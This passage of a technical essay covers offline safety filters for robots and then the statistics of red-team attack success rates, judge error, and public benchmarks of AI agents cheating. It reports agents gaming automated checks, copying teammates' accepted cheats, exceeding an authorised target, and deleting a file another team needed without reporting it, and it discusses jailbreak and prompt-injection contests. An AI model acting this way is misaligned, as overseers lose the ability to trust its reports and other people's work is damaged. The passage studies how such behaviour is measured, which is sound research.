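| Conservative | 1.3% | 79.3% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| In-distribution | 34.7% | 96.0% | 5.1 | 2.23 |

The cost is the number of time steps over the speed limit divided by 20, the number permitted. The Swimmer figures correspond to about 30 violations per run without a filter, 12 with the conservative filter and 102 with the in-distribution filter.

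The conservative filter was the safest in every column, and in the image task it also let the robot reach the goal more often than the plain barrier did. So a penalty meant to add caution doesn't necessarily make a filter more obstructive. A plain barrier can give high scores to unfamiliar states and steer the robot into them, and the penalty makes that less likely.

The average collision rates for the image task make the in-distribution filter look worse than it was. The average without a filter covers two controllers that imitate the recorded data, while the averages with filters also include a hand-written controller that heads for the goal, which collided in 80% of runs with the in-distribution filter. On the two shared controllers, the in-distribution filter cut average collisions from 29% to 12%, compared with 11% for the plain barrier and 0% for the conservative one. Each pairing of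 controller and filter had only 50 runs, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

The hand-written controller probably did worse because it proposes actions unlike those in the record. A filter's target distribution depends on the controller it supervises, so a filter that works with one controller may fail with another.

In a simpler version of the task, where the filter receives the robot's coordinates instead of an image, the plain and conservative barriers both prevented every collision. With the in-distribution filter, the hand-written controller collided in every run and never reached the goal. The two imitating controllers rarely collided but reached the goal in fewer than 10% of runs.

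The Swimmer and Hopper figures probably overstate the filters' performance somewhat. Tabbara and Sibai trained three models with each method, chose the best settings for each model, and kept the best checkpoints (saved versions of the network during training). For Hopper, the best penalty weight ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 across the three conservative models, so an engineer who had to fix the weight in advance might get worse results. The in-distribution filter also used the best cutoff for each model, but it still raised the cost.

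The experiments also don't show that uniform sampling is the right choice. The conservative method always samples uniformly, and Tabbara and Sibai didn't compare this with sampling from the controller while keeping everything else fixed. Their results show that the penalty helped, but not how much of the benefit came from uniform sampling.

### When every sampled state counts as unsafe

Tabbara and Sibai also varied the in-distribution cutoff and tried an extreme version that labels every sampled next state unsafe, whatever its density. They used two network sizes. The table gives average costs.

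| Labelling rule | Swimmer, smaller network | Swimmer, larger network | Hopper, smaller network | Hopper, larger network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 10⁻⁸ | 5.78 | 3.85 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| *p* = 10⁻⁴ | 5.32 | 7.16 | 2.50 | 1.11 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 4.38 | 5.42 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Every sampled state unsafe | 6.92 | 6.63 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| No filter | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The labelling gets stricter from the first row to the fourth, but the cost doesn't consistently rise or fall. All 16 combinations had a higher average cost than no filter. Results differed widely between controllers. With the extreme version and the smaller network, one controller's Swimmer cost rose from 1.65 to 13.63, while another's fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

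The main problem is that the same region receives both safe and unsafe labels. A robot can't move far in one time step, so the states it might reach with random actions lie close to the states it did reach. In the navigation task, it moves at most 0.3 units along each axis per step. A recorded state keeps its safe label while its near neighbours get unsafe ones, and those neighbours may also get safe labels if other recorded runs pass through them.

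Suppose, for simplicity, that the network can score each small region separately and that the training objective has no terms for how scores change over time. Let *s* be a region's share of all the safe labels and *u* its share of all the unsafe ones. The Swimmer and Hopper experiments gave safe labels a weight of 1 and unsafe labels a weight of 1.2, so training makes the region's score positive if *s* is greater than 1.2*u*, and negative otherwise. If most unsafe labels come from sampled neighbours of safe states, *s* and *u* are nearly equal wherever the robot has been. Most of these familiar regions then get negative scores, and small chance differences in the sample determine which ones don't.

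Where the score is negative, the filter pushes the robot toward higher scores, which may not be safer. This may be why Swimmer moved faster under the extreme version. Its average reward rose from 0.32 without a filter to 0.45 and 0.40 for the two network sizes, and it broke the speed limit far more often.

The conservative method lowers the scores of sampled states without labelling them unsafe, while the safe labels in the record still raise the scores of recorded states. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, do assign new labels, but only to recorded states shortly before a collision. They label such a state safe if some action leads from it to a state that is both familiar and judged safe, and unsafe otherwise. They keep the safe labels on recorded runs without a collision and add no imagined neighbouring states to the data.

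### Demanding more support from the record

A filter can also become too strict by requiring too much evidence that a state is safe. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with every state that isn't itself a violation and removes states in rounds. A state survives a round if the controller that produced the recorded data would have at least a minimum probability of taking an action that leads to another surviving state. Raising this minimum makes the check stricter.

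When a simulated drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a permitted region, raising the minimum from 0.005 to 0.2 substantially reduced violations, but raising it to 0.3 increased them again. Reward fell over the whole range. On a similar task with a car, minimums above 0.1 reduced reward and improved safety only a little. On a driving task, the setting hardly mattered.

One reason is that a state removed by mistake can't return, and its removal makes the states that lead to it look less safe, so they may be removed in the next round. The fallback may also contribute, because a stricter check uses it more often. When an action fails the check, the program compares it with nine random variations and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. In a separate experiment, Wang and Zhang always chose actions this way, and the average cost was higher than when they did so only after a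 failed check.

### Learning only from recorded actions

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) avoids drawing extra actions during training. It bases each state's score on the scores of the next states in the record. Ideally the score would reflect the best available action, but searching for that action could cause the overestimates described earlier for untried actions. *V-OCBF* therefore uses *expectile regression*, which penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high. A setting τ controls the imbalance. At 0.5 the estimate is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it moves toward the best outcome in the record.

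Suppose a share *q* of the recorded actions in some state lead to a next state that scores 1, and the rest lead to a next state that scores 0. The estimate is then

$$m=\frac{\tau q}{\tau q+(1-\tau)(1-q)}.$$

If the good action makes up half the record, a τ of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.9. If it makes up a tenth, the same τ gives 0.5. The robot could take the good action in both cases, but the check is more cautious when the record contains fewer examples of it. The method doesn't sample extra actions, so the record is the probe distribution, and its mix of actions still affects how strict the check is.

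Tayal and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle. The imitation controller alone was safe in 48.92% of episodes. Adding a plain barrier raised this to 92.48%, the in-distribution barrier to 92.87%, the conservative barrier to 93.56%, and their own method to 98.28%. In this test, the in-distribution barrier was much safer than no barrier, and the conservative barrier gained only about one percentage point over the plain one.

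The older methods may have done about equally well because of how the data was collected. Tayal and colleagues recorded the car while choosing its steering uniformly at random. Uniform sampling therefore draws actions that the data already covers, with a density ratio close to 1, so few of the extra draws are unfamiliar actions to penalise. For the same reason, few actions should fall below the in-distribution cutoff.

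The best τ differed between tasks. A higher τ raises scores, which makes the filter less strict. On the car, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 increased the share of safe episodes from 96.53% to 98.28%. On Hopper, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the reward from about 97 to 770, and the cost was zero at each setting. At 0.99, the cost rose to 0.27 and the reward fell to 527. Tayal and colleagues suggest that a very high τ makes the score depend too much on rare lucky outcomes.

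A barrier trained with a learned model of the car's motion kept 94.64% of episodes safe, compared with 98.28% for the usual method, which uses recorded next states. The conservative and in-distribution barriers both need such a model to predict the results of their sampled actions. The model's predictions are likely to be worst for unusual actions, and uniform sampling can draw many of those.

### Training on the actions the filter will judge

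A filter can also be unreliable because its training data are too safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Its filter works from camera images, which a network compresses into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. The usual method trains a cautious safety policy together with a critic that evaluates its actions, so the critic's data come almost entirely from that policy, which may never lift the bag. In use, the critic has to evaluate the actions of a controller that is trying to lift it.

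Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of the training runs from the safety policy and half from a task policy. They tested the resulting filter on a fixed lifting motion that always spilled the sweets when no filter intervened. A filter trained without the task policy's runs behaved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. The filter trained on both spilled less often and could still slide the bag along the table. This comparison is closer to a controlled test of the probe distribution, since both versions used the same kind of critic and filter. But it involved about ten trials per method, changed the states as well as the actions in the training data, and didn't test uniform sampling.

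In this case, the less cautious data produced the safer filter. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, so the critic could learn from its runs what happens when a lift goes wrong.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin address the same gap in teams of robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026). They train the robots' policy with a hand-written filter switched on and remove the filter afterwards. The filter prevents collisions during training, but it also keeps near-collisions out of the data, and robots without a filter may well meet them. They therefore generate states in which robots are close to and moving toward obstacles, walls or each other. They compute the action that the filter would choose in each state and train the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter these states during training.

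In simulations with three robots and four obstacles, leaving out the generated states raised collisions from 0% to 8% of episodes. When the same policies controlled 16 robots, leaving them out raised collisions from 7% to 100%. The generated states are harsh, much like those in the extreme labelling experiment, but a filter with known equations of motion supplies the correct response to each, whereas the extreme method assumed that every sampled state was unsafe.

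Training only on the filter's responses, without any reward, cut collisions among the 16 robots further, to 2%. However, the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 99.6% to 92.6%.

Gadipudi and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of a collision. It assumes that the density ratio between the target and probe distributions is at most *C*, meaning that the robots in use visit no region of states more than *C* times as often as the training draws do. The bound is proportional to *C* and fails if the draws leave out a region that the robots visit. It applies to robots that control their velocity directly, whereas the simulated robots in the comparison above control their acceleration.

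### A guarantee that depends on the sampler

Some filters sample while the robot is running. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) checks a proposed action by predicting the state it leads to and drawing *N* possible sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence keeps the robot safe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it uses a safe sequence stored from an earlier step. Poor sampling makes this filter stricter, because the filter blocks an action whenever the draws miss every safe sequence.

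The guarantee limits how often this happens. If

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

and the filter intervenes, then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a share ε of the sampler's sequences are safe. With ε at 0.1 and β at 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 draws. The reasoning is similar to ordinary testing. If more than a tenth of the sequences were safe, 757 draws would almost certainly include one.

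However, ε is relative to the sampler's distribution. If the sampler rarely proposes the one safe route around an obstacle, the guarantee can hold even when the filter blocks safe actions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not measure in absolute terms how restrictive a filter is.

One experiment compared two samplers with 757 draws each over a grid of robot positions. One sampler spreads its draws over several separate routes, and its filter intervened at 4,672 positions. The other concentrates on a single route, and its filter intervened at 5,730, about 23% more. Both satisfied the guarantee, but in a test run, the robot with the second filter got stuck before reaching its goal. Extra draws made less difference than the choice of sampler: with the first sampler, increasing the number of draws twentyfold, from 379 to 7,569, reduced interventions by about 4%.

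The first sampler's filter also raised false alarms. In 100 simulated intersection crossings with five vehicles, it prevented all 15 collisions that happened without it. But it intervened in 38 of the crossings, at least 23 of which would have had no collision without it.

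## What does a red-team success rate measure when the prompts change?

The guarantee for Park and colleagues' robot filter held only relative to the sampler used. A red-team success rate is similarly limited, because the probability it estimates depends on the testers' choice of goals, success criteria and conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues call these three choices together a *probabilistic threat model*. Write *G* for the distribution of goals, *s* for the success criteria, and *C* for the conditions, which cover the attacker's information, resources and number of tries. Together they define the attack success probability,

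$$\alpha=\Pr_{g\sim G}\bigl[\text{an attacker working under } C \text{ obtains a response that meets } s \text{ for goal } g\bigr].$$

(This α is unrelated to the penalty strength and the false-positive budget in earlier sections.) Testers can't work with *G* or *s* directly, so they estimate α by replacing *G* with a list of prompts and *s* with a *judge*, a person or program that labels each response.

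A comparison of two success rates can fail because the rates estimate different probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Doctors would learn little from it about which treatment is better, however many patients took part. A comparison can also fail when the probabilities are comparable but the prompts or the judge are poor substitutes for *G* and *s*. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

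### Harmless prompts in a harmful set

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. When Chu and colleagues sent each prompt once, with no attack added, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was 80% or more. Either the models were very unsafe, or many of the prompts weren't harmful. One prompt in the adult-content category is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how subscriptions on adult websites work.

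Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. They classed seven as borderline and two as harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a jailbreak success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as a sign that the models weren't following the policy.

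A chatbot that refuses the one clear violation and answers everything else would score 90% on these ten prompts. Whether that is a bad result depends on the seven borderline prompts. A chatbot that refuses all ten would score 0%, although refusing the two harmless prompts would be a mistake. Including harmless prompts makes the test stricter and makes systems that refuse too much look safer than they are. Another team might sort the borderline prompts differently, but the two harmless ones add 20 percentage points to the score of any system that answers them. In measurement theory this is a failure of *content validity*, because some of the test's items fall outside the subject it is supposed to cover.

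A test set of only harmful prompts can still favour one system over another. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15% to 50% of the attacks found in public contests also worked on other models. Suppose a tester collects attacks that broke model A and runs them on both A and B. Model A will fail on most of them and B on perhaps a third, even if the two are equally easy to break. If the attacks had been collected from B, B would fail more often. The fixed jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also came from automated attackers trying to break earlier models.

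### One try or 392

Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues determined from the experiment's description that the two rates were calculated differently. Generation Exploitation was given 392 responses per goal, and a goal counted as met if the best response, as chosen by a scoring model, succeeded. Greedy Coordinate Gradient was given one response per goal.

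If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With *p* at 0.01 and *K* at 392, this comes to 0.98. A prompt that works one time in a hundred will therefore almost always count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

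Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 plain prompts, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. In the study by Chu and colleagues, which allowed about the same number of tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and some of the 83% comes from harmless prompts in the set. Still, a paper that reports a best-of-many rate for a new jailbreak should show that the jailbreak does better than repeating the plain prompt.

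These experiments used models from 2023, and their success rates may be very different from those of current models. The arithmetic still applies, and it can reverse a ranking even when both systems are tested with the same goals, judge and number of tries. Suppose system A has a 2% chance of failing on each try at every goal, while system B always fails on 6% of the goals and never on the rest.

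| Tries allowed per goal | Success rate against A | Success rate against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
| 392 | almost 100% | 6% |

A looks three times as safe as B on one try, but about ten times less safe with 50 tries per goal. We can't tell from a one-try average which pattern a system follows. In their Llama 2 experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found that some settings left the one-try rate near 20% but spread the chance of success over more prompts, and the best-of-49 rate rose with that spread.

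Recent contests show how far apart the two kinds of rate can be. Zou, a co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, reported a 100% attack success rate against the agents (models that can take actions, such as running commands) in its public contests, but only one policy violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true, because an attacker with a 4% chance of success per chat has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 chats. Zou was probably describing a month-long contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants in that contest made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025).

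The contest covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours, so each pairing of a model with a behaviour received about 1,860 attempts on average. With that many attempts, a one-in-400 chance of success on each gives a 99% chance of at least one success. A company that refused to release any model with a successful attack would probably have blocked all 22, while one that accepted a success rate of up to 5% per attempt would have passed the average model.

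### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with suitable prompts and a fixed number of tries, the rate depends on the judge. Write TPR and FPR for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, counting a successful attack as a positive. For one try per goal,

$$\text{expected rate}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each with an α of 0.5, and a judge that is about 80% accurate on the responses from each. The judge recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and mislabels 16% of the failures as successes. For the second system, it recognises 90% and mislabels 30%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 0.46 and 0.60, even though the systems are equally safe. A report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the difference in its error rates.

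Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models. In the same work, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured with a rule-based judge. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

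False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose α is 0.5%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is only 1%. The expected rate is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the truth, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are the judge's mistakes. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for α:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

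But the tester needs the error rates for each system separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely measure them.

Judging is harder still when a model must decide whether an agent cheated somewhere in a long task. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test in which eight models searched 169 agent logs for cheating. The logs averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of cheats that a model finds with the share of its accusations that are correct.) But naming the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run involved cheating, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found a model judge "highly effective" on programming tasks when the cases were unambiguous. A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the probe distribution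 used to test it. The researchers had inserted the cheating into 128 of Meta's 169 logs, and a judge might do better or worse on cheating that agents devised themselves.

These errors can be reduced, but each method changes what the rate covers. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from old agent logs, but warned that its review tool could have missed others. That removes most false alarms but not the misses, so the resulting rates are more likely to be too low than too high. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. This avoids most of the problems with judges, but the rate then covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that finds a different one may go uncounted.

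### Twenty-five scenarios of cheating

The same questions apply to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes a ranking of 20 models by how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 62.8%.

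Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead counts cheating to pass an automated check, which wouldn't obviously include deleting the file. Two cheating rates can therefore differ because of *s*, even when the models and tasks are the same.

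It's also unclear what larger set of tasks the 25 scenarios represent. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them rather than drawing them at random from a larger list, and the average gives each scenario a weight of 4%, whether agents meet that situation daily or once a year. If every scenario offers a tempting shortcut, which would be a sensible way to design such a test, the scores will overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where many tasks offer no shortcut.

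Complaints from users suggest a different mix of problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, but only 6% as reward hacking, the usual technical name for this kind of cheating. The deleted file would probably have been given one of the first two labels. We can't get the right weights from this collection either, because people post about the runs that upset them and nobody counts the runs that went well.

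A rough calculation shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of scenarios. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario and never on the other 24. If Gray Swan added one scenario on which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated and Claude Fable 5.2 never did, their scores would become 4.6% and 3.9%, reversing their order. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra behind Gemini 3.8 Flash would take 16 added scenarios on which Astra always cheated and Flash never did. A small change to the set could therefore reorder the best models, but almost any reasonable change would leave a gap between the best and the worst.

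Running each scenario more often wouldn't make the order much more secure. If cheating rates vary between scenarios with variance *b*², and individual runs add variance *w*² within a scenario, the variance of the average over *m* scenarios with *r* runs each is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(b^2+\frac{w^2}{r}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term. If a model always cheats on one scenario in 25 and never on the others, its average is 4%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points from the choice of scenarios alone. Running each scenario a thousand times would not reduce that error. The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent draws, but the 25 scenarios share 11 environments, so some probably resemble each other. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the 8.0% score of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

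The conditions of testing can matter as much as the choice of model. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, who could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. The gap between 33% and 94% is about as wide as the whole range of Gray Swan's ranking. A company that runs agents in teams might therefore see much more cheating than it would expect from tests of isolated agents, and the model that cheats least alone may not be the one that cheats least after seeing a teammate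 do it.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that models rank differently on a different set of tasks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had examined for cheating in cybersecurity tests had cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The three OpenAI models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's on these tests, whereas OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's ranking. But the institute tested older models than the ones at the top of that ranking, so OpenAI may simply have improved. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models on both sets of tasks.

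*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025. It reports that small changes to the prompts shifted the cheating rates a good deal, and calls such evaluations "noisy and easy to game". Even so, OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most across the scenarios, which fits the idea that only large gaps are robust.

Rankings are more likely to change when the tested weakness changes too. Gray Swan also measures resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although they trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on cheating. He also says that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number, this presumably means that attackers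 achieved 94.3% of their goals within 15 attempts. Readers who took it as a success rate per attempt would think the model far weaker than it is.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. Keeping the items private guards against one form of this problem, but it also means outsiders can't go through the 25 scenarios the way Chouldechova and colleagues went through the 160 prompts.

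### Searching for failures

Many red-teamers would reply that they never meant to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and say their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". If someone gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, the developers have something to fix, no matter how unusual the prompt was or how many tries it took. For this purpose it makes sense to count the best of 392 responses and to choose prompts that look nothing like normal use, though a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

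Testers who search well also lose some comparability. Zou argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt to each system. But when attackers adapt, each system faces different prompts, though testers can keep the procedure the same, such as the pool of attackers and the time they have. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest worked roughly this way, with 4,508 people attacking models whose names they didn't know. They sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of their attempts succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

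Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model. If only the other 3,329 had entered, every model would have scored 0%. The contest gives a better idea of what a determined crowd can do than a fixed list of prompts would, but its rates depend on who took part, so a release limit based on them would become stricter or laxer as the participants changed.

Testers can rarely calculate a comparable success rate from a search afterwards, because that requires a record of every attempt, including the failures, with its settings and the judge's decision. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own Llama 2 experiments because reanalysing existing logs wasn't enough to answer their questions.

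## Can a failure rate found in testing be converted into a rate in use?

A failure rate found in testing can be roughly converted into a rate in use if the test inputs come from real use. OpenAI had new models respond to old ChatGPT conversations and used the results to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of five, though one was 21 times too low. Converting the results of a test on other inputs is harder, and if that test found no failures, testers have very little evidence from which to estimate a rate.

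### What a clean result rules out

If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent test inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. For 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the bound is about 0.6%. The bound applies only to the distribution the prompts came from.

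Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and we think the two rates are equally likely. A run of 520 clean prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, so its probability falls from 50% to 44%. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a given testing budget. The same 520 prompts are much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

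| Failure rates compared | Odds of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut those odds tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 0.5% | × 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | × 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | × 0.97 | 46,049 |

If 100,000 prompts is the largest practical test, as Kaur assumes, clean results are nearly useless for telling very low failure rates apart. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no failures in a test of that size lowers the odds of that rate, relative to half that rate, by less than half.

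OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. With that comparison, even 20 runs without a failure would be enough to show a real improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would produce them only about once in 480,000 tries. But the same 20 runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

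Testers need fewer trials if their method distinguishes sharply between safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team can't break a new system, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At the rates in the middle row of the table, testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds by as much. If the team could also break 90% of safe systems, failing to break a new system would not change the odds that it is unsafe.

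To measure the first of these rates, testers have to run the attack on a system they already know to be unsafe. Kaur says that labs routinely build such systems but almost never report the result. A campaign also counts as only one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. It can show whether the team is able to break the system, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use.

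The prompts on a fixed list may not be independent. Many test sets contain groups of prompts written from one template, and a system that handles one prompt in a group will tend to handle the others. If groups contain *m* prompts on average and results within a group have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, this leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

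Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, has a related problem. Four of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

### Reweighting the prompts

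When a test does find failures, importance sampling can convert the result, using the density-ratio identity from earlier. Testers draw inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from the probe distribution *Q*, record each failure as *h* = 1, and calculate

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,h(x_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

On average this gives the true failure rate under the target distribution *P*, provided that *Q* covers every input on which the system might fail in use. A single estimate can still be far off if a few weights are large. The *effective sample size* gives a rough idea of how much information is left after weighting:

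$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. Ten are of a kind 50 times as common in use as in the test, so each has a weight of 50, and the other 990 each have a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. One failure among the ten heavy prompts would add five percentage points to the estimated failure rate, while one among the others would add 0.05 points.

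Finding no failures on these 1,000 prompts would be particularly misleading. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% for 1,000 prompts and about 7.7% for 39, but even 7.7% is too low. Ten prompts without a failure can't rule out a 26% failure rate on prompts of their kind, which make up half of real use, so the overall failure rate could be about 13%.

The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic, because it depends only on the weights and not on where the failures are. An input that never fails adds nothing to the estimate, however large its weight. Ideally, testers would draw only inputs that fail, in proportion to how common each is in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would give that rate. Testers can't do this without knowing where the failures are, but they can search for them and adjust their sampling as they go.

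Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this for school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. Their program first draws versions uniformly, then shifts its draws toward the names and numbers that appear in the failures. This works because the failures cluster. On one template, about 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. The program also keeps drawing some versions uniformly, which limits the weights. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

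Kim and colleagues could calculate exact weights because they had defined *P* themselves, as a uniform distribution over a known list. Nobody knows the probability that a ChatGPT user will send a particular message next month. Testers can instead reweight whole categories, as in the earlier chatbot example, but this assumes that the test prompts in a category are as difficult as the real ones.

That assumption looks doubtful for public test sets. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, though, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

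### Reweighting the answers

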